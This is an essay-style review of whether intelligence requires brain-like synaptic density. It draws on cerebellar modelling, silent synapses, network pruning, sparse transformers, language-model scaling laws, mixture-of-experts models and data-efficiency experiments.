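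*Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* models a small ball of cerebellar tissue with about 180 mossy-fibre endings and 480 granule cells. Two randomly wired granule cells would share 0.09 inputs on average if each had four inputs, and 45 if each had 90. If the fibres are independent, all connections are equally strong and the threshold is left out, the formula gives a dimension of about 127 for four inputs and about 4 for 90. Four inputs per cell already allow 42 million combinations, far more than 480 cells could use, so more inputs would add little variety.

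Litwin-Kumar and colleagues found that the dimension peaks at about the number of inputs that anatomists observe, both in granule cells and in the equivalent fruit fly cells, which have about seven inputs each. A limit on total connections strengthens the case for few inputs per cell, since 1,920 connections can supply 480 cells with four inputs each but only 21 cells with 90.

Other models mostly give similar results. In the model of the ball of tissue, sparse wiring made learning faster and dense wiring did not. Billings, Piasini and colleagues (2014), in *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding*, found that few connections per neuron were best for representing inputs using few active cells, without losing information. Many such studies tested only random sorting tasks, but *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* tested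 smoother relationships between input and output, and the best number of inputs was still small. *Flexible neural connectivity under constraints on total connection strength* offers a different explanation for the fly's cells. If a neuron can support only a limited total synaptic strength, the number of inputs that gives it the most ways to divide that strength grows roughly in proportion to the total. On that account, cells may have few inputs because their total synaptic strength is small.

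The argument for few inputs depends on random wiring. When Litwin-Kumar and colleagues let learning adjust the connections into the recombining cells, dense wiring worked better than sparse wiring. A neuron that can learn which of its 7,000 inputs to use can reduce the strength of the irrelevant ones to zero, so it can do anything it could do with only four of them. The theory therefore predicts that neurons have many inputs where a teaching signal shapes their synapses, as in Purkinje cells, and it may explain why cortical neurons have thousands.

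### Synapses with no strength

A neuron that can choose among many inputs may end up using a minority of them. *Optimal Information Storage and the Distribution of Synaptic Weights* (Brunel, Hakim and colleagues, 2004) models the Purkinje cell as a single artificial unit that fires if its weighted inputs exceed a threshold. The connection strengths could be zero or positive but not negative, because the granule cells that supply the inputs only excite. The team asked what the strengths would look like if the cell had learned as many random pairs of input and output as it could.

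At least half of the cell's synapses would have zero strength, and the share rises if the cell has to give the right answer despite noise. In a simulation of learning, the zeros arise because each time the cell fires by mistake, all the synapses that were active are weakened. After many mistakes, many synapses have reached zero and can't go any lower.

This fits measurements from rats. Anatomy suggests that when a granule cell's axon crosses a Purkinje cell's dendrites, the two form a synapse more than half the time, but electrical recordings detect a working connection in only about a tenth of pairs. So about 80% of the synapses seem to be silent, meaning they have no detectable effect. The strengths of the others also matched the model's predictions, and the fit was best for a cell that had used 97% of its capacity. But the team chose the model's noise setting to fit the data, and the synapses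 could be silent for another reason, such as immaturity.

The team estimates that a Purkinje cell can learn up to 40,000 associations, or 5 kilobytes, which is about 0.27 bits per synapse. Bartol's team calculated 4.7 bits per synapse from synapse sizes, and Morris's team measured 3.6 bits per parameter. If cortical synapses were similar to the Purkinje cell's, each would store less than a tenth as much as a parameter, which is below the range estimated earlier. But the 0.27-bit figure comes from a model of one type of cell, and nobody has measured what the cell has actually learned.

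In 2016 Brunel extended the approach to the cortex in *Is cortical connectivity optimized for storing information?* He studied a network of excitatory neurons that stores as many patterns of activity as possible, and again a large share of the connection strengths were zero. A zero represents a place where an axon passes close enough to a dendrite to form a synapse but hasn't formed one. The predicted network also had more pairs of neurons connected in both directions than random wiring would produce, which matches recordings from the cortex.

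Only the cerebellar result seems to count against N1, the premise that most of the brain's synapses do useful work. Silent synapses in the cerebellum are visible under a microscope, so any total includes them, but they appear to do nothing at present. The zeros in the cortex are missing synapses, so they aren't among the 150 trillion, and the result doesn't suggest that any of those are idle. In both cases, though, the neuron needed the option of using a connection before learning ruled it out, because a neuron that had only the surviving connections from birth would have had to start with the right ones.

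Connections of zero strength arise because a synapse can't switch between exciting and inhibiting. *Optimal learning with excitatory and inhibitory synapses* (Ingrosso, 2020) found that they also appear when a neuron has both kinds of synapse. A parameter in an ordinary artificial network can change sign, so it passes through zero instead of stopping there. Engineers who want a sparse artificial network usually have to delete connections.

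### Deleting connections after training

In 1989, LeCun helped develop one of the first methods for pruning a neural network's connections. By 2018, engineers could often delete 90% of a trained network's connections without losing accuracy, but a network with the same sparse wiring learned poorly if they trained it from scratch. Frankle and Carbin found an exception in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018).

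They trained a network with 266,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits and deleted the weakest fifth of its connections. They then reset the remaining connections to the random strengths they had started with, trained the smaller network, and repeated the process. The smaller networks worked well:

| Connections left | Result compared with the full network |
|---|---|
| 21% | Reached its lowest error on held-out digits 38% sooner |
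| 13.5% | Accuracy 0.3 percentage points higher |
| 3.6% | About the same speed and accuracy |

With 3.6% of its connections left, the network had fewer than 10,000. The average unit in its first layer had dropped from 784 inputs, one for each pixel, to about 28. Three networks trained to classify small photographs also stayed above their original accuracy with slightly more than 2% of their connections.

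The starting strengths were essential. When Frankle and Carbin kept the wiring but drew new random strengths, accuracy fell below the original network's once 21% of the connections were left. With the original strengths, it did not fall below that level until 2.9% were left. They call a subnetwork that happens to start with suitable strengths a winning ticket. They conjecture, but did not test, that large networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks and so are more likely to contain a winning ticket.

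Recognising digits is an easy task, and their network was much bigger than necessary. Large language models have fewer unneeded connections. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) removed 50 to 60% of the connections from two models with about 175 billion parameters, OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B. Without any retraining, the models predicted text almost as well as before.

Their method adjusts the remaining connections to make up for each deletion. Suppose two inputs to a unit always have the same value, and their connections have strengths of 0.3 and 0.5. Deleting the first changes the unit's output, but raising the second to 0.8 restores it exactly. Real inputs overlap only partly, so some error is left. The method estimates that error for each connection as

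w² ÷ [H⁻¹],

where w is the connection's strength and [H⁻¹] is a number, calculated from sample text, that is larger when other inputs can take over its role. It then deletes the connections with the smallest errors. Simply deleting the weakest connections without adjusting the others preserved OPT-175B's accuracy only up to 10% and ruined the model beyond 30%.

Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones at the same level of pruning, so the share of connections a model can lose seems to grow with its size. But both models were trained on little text for their size by later standards, and a model that has learned more may have fewer connections it can lose.

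Which connections engineers remove also matters. Frantar and Alistarh note that engineers can remove 90% of the individual connections in a common image-recognition network, but struggle to remove more than half if they have to delete whole units. This supports the organisation view's premise that arrangement matters.

Pruning has reduced the number of connections in large language models by a factor of 2 or 2.5. If brains were as redundant as OPT-175B, a 60% cut would leave the human neocortex with about 60 trillion synapses, so the human version of the claim could still be true with a threshold in the tens of trillions. Pruning experiments on small networks suggest that much larger cuts are possible, but only for tasks that are nothing like general intelligence.

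### The same connections spread over more units

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI ran nearly the ideal experiment on density, although their aim was to make language models easier to understand. They trained small models on computer code and forced most connection strengths to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero.

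Removing more connections from a model of fixed size made it worse at predicting code. Making the model wider while keeping the number of working connections fixed, so that each unit had fewer, made it better. In these models, more connections helped, but concentrating them in fewer units did not. The trained networks that Wildenberg's team compared with macaque and mouse brains fit this pattern, since a penalty on connections left the larger networks with fewer connections per unit.

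A wider model has more places to put each connection, and their placement can store information, as it may in the brain. If 1 in 1,000 possible connections exists, recording which ones exist takes about 11 bits per existing connection, but nobody has measured how much information these models stored this way.

The wide models were also easier to interpret. One model used a circuit with 12 parts and nine connections to decide whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. On a set of simple tasks like this, circuits in sparse models were about a sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

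But sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Today's chips are built to multiply whole blocks of numbers, so they gain little from zeros scattered through a block. The training method also left many units unused. In a brain, a missing synapse takes up no space and uses no energy, so engineers' preference for dense layers is weak evidence that intelligence needs them. Gao's team also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of working connections while keeping the models interpretable, and predicting code is only one kind of task.

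### Why sparse networks are hard to train

Even the models Gao's team trained began with all their connections and lost them gradually during training. Starting with a sparse network is harder for several reasons.

One problem with starting from a sparse network is that the engineer has to choose the wiring before the network has learned anything. That choice may leave out a useful connection, and ordinary training can't add it.

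Weak signals are another problem. Engineers usually set the starting strengths so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. If 90% of a unit's inputs are missing and the starting strengths aren't adjusted, its total is typically about a third of the intended size (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). After five such layers, the signal is down to 0.3% of its intended size. The corrections that backpropagation sends through the network shrink too. *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (2020) shows that choosing starting strengths to suit each unit's number of inputs helps, but that the corrections can remain weak throughout training.

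The wiring also has to suit the starting connection strengths. Units in the same layer are interchangeable at first, and chance determines which of them will come to detect, say, a vertical edge. Wiring taken from one trained network may give unit 12 the right inputs for this, while a new random start favors unit 7. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025), Adnan, Jain and colleagues reordered the wiring to match the new start, and the sparse networks then classified images considerably better than with the original order. However, the reordering relies on methods for matching trained networks, so it still requires dense training.

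In language models, connections that exist for only part of training still contribute to the result. *The Journey Matters* (2025) compared more than 80 combinations of pruning schedule, final sparsity and length of training. The same formula predicted the error of both dense and sparse models when it used the average number of parameters over training. A model that shrinks steadily from 4 billion parameters to 1 billion has an average of 2.5 billion, so the formula predicts that it will do about as well as a dense model of that size. The pruned model takes much less computation to run than the dense one, but it needed the extra connections to learn.

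Sparsity may help more when training lasts longer. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023) found that the best share of connections to remove rises with the amount of training. In *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), models with half their connections removed kept learning from repeated text for longer than dense models. The constant for how slowly repeated text loses its value was 4.4 for dense models and about 6.9 for sparse ones. In the usual form of such a formula, this means that repeating a text endlessly is worth at most as much as new text 5.4 times as long for a dense model, and 7.9 times as long for a sparse one. The researchers fitted the formula to models of up to 1.92 billion parameters, counted before removal, and checked it on models of up to 7.68 billion, less than a hundredth the size of the largest language models.

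Dynamic sparse training keeps the network sparse throughout training but changes which connections exist as it learns. It has worked in image recognition and several other fields. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) describes it as underexplored for large language models, so it isn't yet clear whether they can learn without starting with extra connections.

This suggests an analogy with the surplus synapses of childhood. Perhaps they make learning easier (premise C2) by providing more options, and the adult brain needs fewer synapses because it has already selected among them. If so, doing a task can require far fewer connections than learning it.

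Synaptic pruning in the brain is only loosely like pruning in artificial networks. Huttenlocher counted about 50% more synapses at the childhood peak than in adulthood, while Frankle and Carbin's networks started with more than 25 times as many connections as they needed to keep. Even in childhood, each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. The brain also forms some new synapses throughout life, which makes it more like a network in dynamic sparse training than one that engineers prune. A real test would be to raise animals whose brains never form the surplus synapses and see whether they learn less well.

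### Inputs per unit in a language model

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about 1.04 trillion parameters. According to its published configuration, the model represents each piece of text between layers as a list of 7,168 numbers. Nearly all of its parameters belong to units that take the whole list as input, so each of these units has 7,168 inputs. For comparison, Tang's group found an average of 6,940 synapses per neuron in the human neocortex.

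The match is a coincidence, and it holds only if we count one set of connections. Each unit in Kimi K2 has a second set of 7,168 incoming connections, which controls how much of its signal gets through, and counting both sets gives 14,336. Either way, a unit in the model has at least as many inputs as an average cortical neuron.

What the model lacks is units. It has 60 layers with 385 groups of 2,048 units each, plus one smaller layer:

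60 × 385 × 2,048 ≈ 47 million.

(It uses only a few of these groups for any one piece of text, but that doesn't change the number of inputs per unit.) The human cortex has 16.3 billion neurons, or about 340 times as many. Artificial networks therefore have fewer total connections than the brain, but not fewer inputs per unit.

Having more inputs per unit doesn't reliably make a model better, either. OPT-175B, from 2022, has 12,288 inputs per unit, or about 4,900 after Frantar and Alistarh pruned 60% of its connections. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from 2025, has 2,880 and is far more capable, although its training was also very different.

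The units in these models all have thousands of inputs, so none of the models refutes the idea that each unit needs that many. The units in Gao's sparse models have far fewer, but those models are too small to show whether a network wired that way could be generally intelligent.

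## What scaling language models has shown

Large language models are a better test of whether intelligence needs dense connections than small sparse networks are, because they attempt many kinds of problem and range from a few million parameters to more than a trillion. The largest open models have only about a hundredth as many parameters as the neocortex has synapses. If they match people on many kinds of problem, that would be strong evidence against the claim that intelligence in general needs a web of connections as dense as the brain's.

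A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters in the model, the amount of training text and the amount of computation used.

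### A formula for the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. With enough text, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network mattered far less. A model with 6 layers, each 4,288 numbers wide, came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers, each 1,600 wide. The two have about 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters by the team's formula, but most units in the wide model have 2.7 times as many inputs. So for a given number of parameters, the number of inputs per unit made little difference to the loss. Shape may matter more for practical tasks. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) cites work in which the number of layers had an unusually strong effect on performance in such tasks.

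Kaplan's team advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that the model and the text should grow equally, each to about 3.2 times its size. Kaplan's team had mostly trained smaller models and had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less text look less effective than it was.

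Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the extra loss from too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from too little text. Researchers fit the constants A, B, a and b to the results.

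The original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early. Their own fit was

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

With these constants, the formula shows why Hoffmann's model Chinchilla beat Gopher, a model four times its size:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
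|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Training a language model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Gopher and Chinchilla therefore took roughly the same amount of computation to train, but Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, it scored 67.5%, over 7 points more than Gopher.

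For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when a 1% increase in parameters would help as much as a 1% increase in text. That happens when

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

For Chinchilla, both sides are about 0.028. For Gopher, they are 0.018 and 0.048, which suggests that more text would have improved it much more than more parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as computation grows, because a and b are nearly equal. That ratio is about 20.

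More recent work disputes the details. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the same formula to models of up to 600 million parameters and got exponents of 0.283 and 0.435. Those exponents imply that a model trained with ten times the computation should have 4 times as many parameters and 2.5 times as much text, which falls between Hoffmann's advice and Kaplan's. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) compares two forms of the law and finds that their recommended sizes agree only over a fairly small range of computation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that Hoffmann's formula generally fits poorly and has no theoretical basis.

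These disputes are about the exact shape of the curve and the best use of computation. Neither the disputes nor the formula points to a number of parameters at which models suddenly improve. Using Besiroglu's constants, the formula predicts that going from 1.05 trillion parameters to 150 trillion, the number of synapses in the neocortex, would lower the loss by 0.026 with the text held fixed. The predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is the same size. Chinchilla was a real improvement, but the two models hardly differ in whether they are intelligent.

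This is a very long extrapolation, since the largest model in Hoffmann's experiments had about 16 billion parameters. A particular skill can also change a lot when loss changes only a little. So a defender of the general version could still hope for a jump above a trillion parameters, but nothing in the measured trend suggests one.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its units into groups called experts, and a small network called a router chooses a few experts for each token. The parameters that the model uses for a token are called its active parameters. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes a model of the same name with about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the model does roughly as much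 arithmetic per token as a dense model a twentieth of its size.

For stored knowledge, a model's total parameters are the better number to compare with the brain's synapses. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 41 mixture-of-experts models on obscure facts and found that total parameters explained 67% of the differences in their scores, while active parameters, the ones used for each token, explained 41%. Active parameters are the better measure of the work done at any moment. The neocortex has about 143 times as many connections as Mistral Large 4 has in total, and about 3,000 times as many as the model uses for a token. But only a few of the brain's neurons fire at a time as well, so the second ratio compares all of the neocortex's connections with only the active part of the model.

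In 2022 it was unclear whether the mixture-of-experts design would suit the largest models. Hoffmann and colleagues cited evidence that its advantage shrinks as models grow, though they thought the experiments might have underestimated that advantage because they trained every model on the same amount of text. Developers have since used the design for some of the largest open models, including Kimi K2.

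### Ability per parameter

Chinchilla showed that a smaller model can beat a larger one if it learns from more text. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly such gains have accumulated. They define a model's "capability density" (which has nothing to do with synaptic density) as

parameters a reference model would need to get the same score ÷ parameters the model actually has.

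A 2-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. To estimate what size of reference model would match a given score, the team trained small reference models and fitted a formula for their loss on the test answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts loss into test scores. For this curve they used established open models, because the small ones mostly scored no better than chance.

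The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months across 29 open models, based on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. For example, MiniCPM-1, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched a 7-billion-parameter model that was about four months older. The version published in 2025 covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development*. At that rate, the highest density would increase about 170-fold over those 26 months.

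I would not read that as a 170-fold improvement in design, though.

The reference formula assumes 1 trillion training tokens, but developers now train some small models on far more. Chinchilla's ratio was 20 tokens per parameter, while Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, mention ratios of 2,000. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers overtrain small models because small models are cheap to run. Part of the rise in density therefore comes from more text per parameter. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate also depends on the choice of tests. Their team develops the MiniCPM models, which do well by this measure.

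*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* argues that the densing law holds for reasoning but not for facts. Bojie Li asked models questions at seven levels of obscurity, such as the year a little-known museum opened. A model can't work out such a date, so it has to have stored it. Among 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Among models of the same size, scores rose by 0.13 points for each month later a model was released, which is indistinguishable from zero, whereas the densing law implies 1.29. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models of the same size gained about 2 points a month, though the developers reported those scores themselves.

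So better methods have let networks reason with fewer connections, as premise C3 of the capacity view predicts. But the number of facts a parameter can hold has stayed about the same, which fits the limits on bits per parameter described earlier. A model's score on obscure facts is therefore a poor guide to how many parameters intelligence needs, since no person knows most of those facts.

### Seven million parameters

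In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) built a small network called the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and about 7 million parameters, and tested it on ARC-AGI, a collection of reasoning puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

The model makes up for its small size by reusing the same parameters. It starts with a rough answer and working notes in the form of numbers. It updates the notes several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the existing notes, and then uses them to revise the answer. It can repeat this process up to 16 times, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It solved 45% of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2, more than most language models at the time, including some with over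 10,000 times as many parameters. The best large models have since overtaken it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

The small model's skill is very narrow. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) notes that its training relied on many altered copies of the puzzles, and *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) points out that models of this kind learn from scratch on the competition's tasks. The count of 7 million parameters also excludes a separate set of numbers that identify each task. The model can't hold a conversation or answer a question about history, so it doesn't refute the general version. It does show that repeated steps can sometimes replace connections in a network, and that a good score on one kind of reasoning puzzle is weak evidence of general intelligence.

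### What about a trillion parameters can do

The developers of the leading closed models don't disclose their parameter counts. Li estimated them from how many obscure facts each model knew. He put GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and Claude Fable 5 at about 3.5 trillion, with a range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. The highest upper limit for any model was 17.1 trillion, about a ninth of the number of synapses in the neocortex. But Li had only two open models of known size to calibrate the estimates above a trillion, and the method underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer.

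Open models are better evidence because anyone can count their parameters. They can now do roughly what the best closed models could do four months ago, if the estimate in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) still holds. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in Li's study, has 1.6 trillion.

Some tasks that are hard for people need even fewer. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a version, Speciale, with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. The company reports that Speciale reached the gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and correctly answered 85.7% of the questions in GPQA Diamond. Experts with doctorates scored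 about 70% on the same questions when OpenAI tested them for *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024).

These results suggest that a system doesn't need 10¹⁴ connections to solve difficult problems in mathematics, programming and science. A synapse seems to store about as much as a parameter or somewhat more, so the storage measurements don't support defending that threshold by counting each parameter as about 150 synapses. A chip's speed and the model's written-out working might compensate for having fewer connections, but then 10¹⁴ connections would not be strictly necessary.

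A stronger reply is that contest problems and exam questions are only part of intelligence. They are short, come with all the necessary information, and have answers that a computer or an examiner can check, which also makes them convenient to train on. Defenders of the general version can also point out that language models need far more text than a person does, learn little after training, and fail unevenly. If a shortage of connections causes these shortcomings, the general version could still be true.

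### Would more connections reduce the need for text?

Mordecki estimates that a person encounters 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood, while the largest models train on about 10¹³ words or tokens, roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as many. The comparison leaves out what a child sees and touches, which LeCun considers the more important source of knowledge. But people born blind take in far less visual information and still learn to speak and reason, so sight can't fully explain the difference.

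Larger models do learn more from each token, as Kaplan's team found. Besiroglu's formula gives an idea of how much this could help. To reach a loss of 2.0, it predicts that a model would need:

- about 620 billion tokens with 70 billion parameters
- about 210 billion tokens with 1 trillion parameters
- about 135 billion tokens with 150 trillion parameters

Giving a model as many parameters as the neocortex has synapses would therefore cut the text it needs by a factor of less than five, and the model would still need at least 135 times as much text as a person encounters. But the formula assumes that a model trains on each text only once, and a model with limited text can train on it repeatedly.

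Rereading is worth only a limited amount of new text, and Qin's team measured how that limit, R\*, depends on the model's size. In multiples of the original text, the fitted formula was

R\* = K × (D/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41,

where K is a constant. For a fixed text, the two powers of N almost cancel, leaving N^0.01, so a larger model gains hardly any more from endless rereading than a smaller one. The exponents are uncertain, and the models were small, but the result gives no support to the idea that size alone would let a model learn from as little text as a person does.

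In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the other side, that extra connections can be useful when text is scarce. They found that larger models overfit repeated text sooner, learning its accidental details and getting worse at predicting new text. But for the same computation, a larger model that read the text fewer times did better. With 500 million tokens, a model with 2.2 billion parameters that read them 3 times had a perplexity of 17.7, against 20.4 for a model with 700 million parameters that read them 10 times. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.)

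Kim and colleagues tested how far this goes. They gave models only 200 million tokens of text and as much computation as they could use. With ordinary settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. The team then greatly increased weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling connection strengths towards zero. Now larger models were always better, but by less and less. The fitted loss was

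L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters the formula gives about 3.47, so an unlimited number of further connections would gain only about 0.04.

Dividing the parameters among separate networks worked better. The team trained several models of 300 million parameters from different random starts and averaged their predictions. Three of these models, totalling 900 million parameters, beat the 3.43 that the formula predicts for a single model of unlimited size. The researchers suggest that each network picks up different features of the text. This is good evidence for the organisation view, because the arrangement of the parameters mattered more than their number.

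They also trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate eight such networks combined. It kept 83% of the combined networks' improvement over the best ordinary model of that size and still beat 3.43. The extra connections helped with learning, but the finished model could do without most of them, in line with premise C2 of the capacity view.

The team estimates that combining unlimited model size with an unlimited number of models would match the standard method trained on 5.17 times as much text. That is a large improvement for engineers, but tiny compared with a gap of at least 10,000 times.

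The best defense of the view that intelligence needs dense synapses is that nobody has tested a ratio of connections to experience close to the brain's. Kim's largest model had 7 parameters for each token of text. If a person encounters a billion words, the neocortex has about 150,000 synapses for each one. Perhaps a network needs that many connections per word to learn from so little text. But the measured curves flatten long before that ratio, and people may learn efficiently because they have a better learning method or abilities that evolution built in. The experiments measured how today's language models respond to extra parameters, and a network with a different learning method might respond differently.

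### Learning after training and uneven failure

Developers usually fix a model's parameters after training. The model can still use new information in the text it is given, for example to follow the rules of a game it has never seen, but it loses that information once the text is gone unless someone supplies it again. A person who learns a game on Monday, by contrast, can keep improving at it all week.

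Having too few connections doesn't force developers to stop training a model, because they can resume whenever they like. Kim and colleagues did this with an existing model and mathematical text. By training on the text repeatedly and combining several models, they got better results from 4 billion tokens than the usual method got from 73 billion. The difficulty is adding knowledge continually without damaging what the model has already learned. More units might help, since they reduce interference between concepts, but these studies didn't test that. Ahmad attributes the brain's ability to keep learning to how the cortex is organised, an explanation that doesn't depend on its total number of synapses.

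Whether more parameters would make failures less uneven depends on the type of failure. They clearly help with missing facts, because larger models store more of them. Li's models could often name a prominent institution or landmark but not give the year it was founded or built, with average scores of 73% and 47%. On questions about years, they gave a wrong answer 37 to 47% of the time instead of responding that they didn't know. Reasoning before answering can also help, without adding parameters. On the second most obscure level of questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16.5% when it answered directly and 46.4% when it reasoned first.

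The evidence suggests that better methods do more than extra connections to reduce errors of reasoning. Successive models of the same size gained 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, or about 24 points a year, so a shortage of parameters can't have caused most of the mistakes that the newer models avoid. It could still cause the remaining mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to train models that differ only in size and see whether the larger ones stop failing on problems that people find easy.
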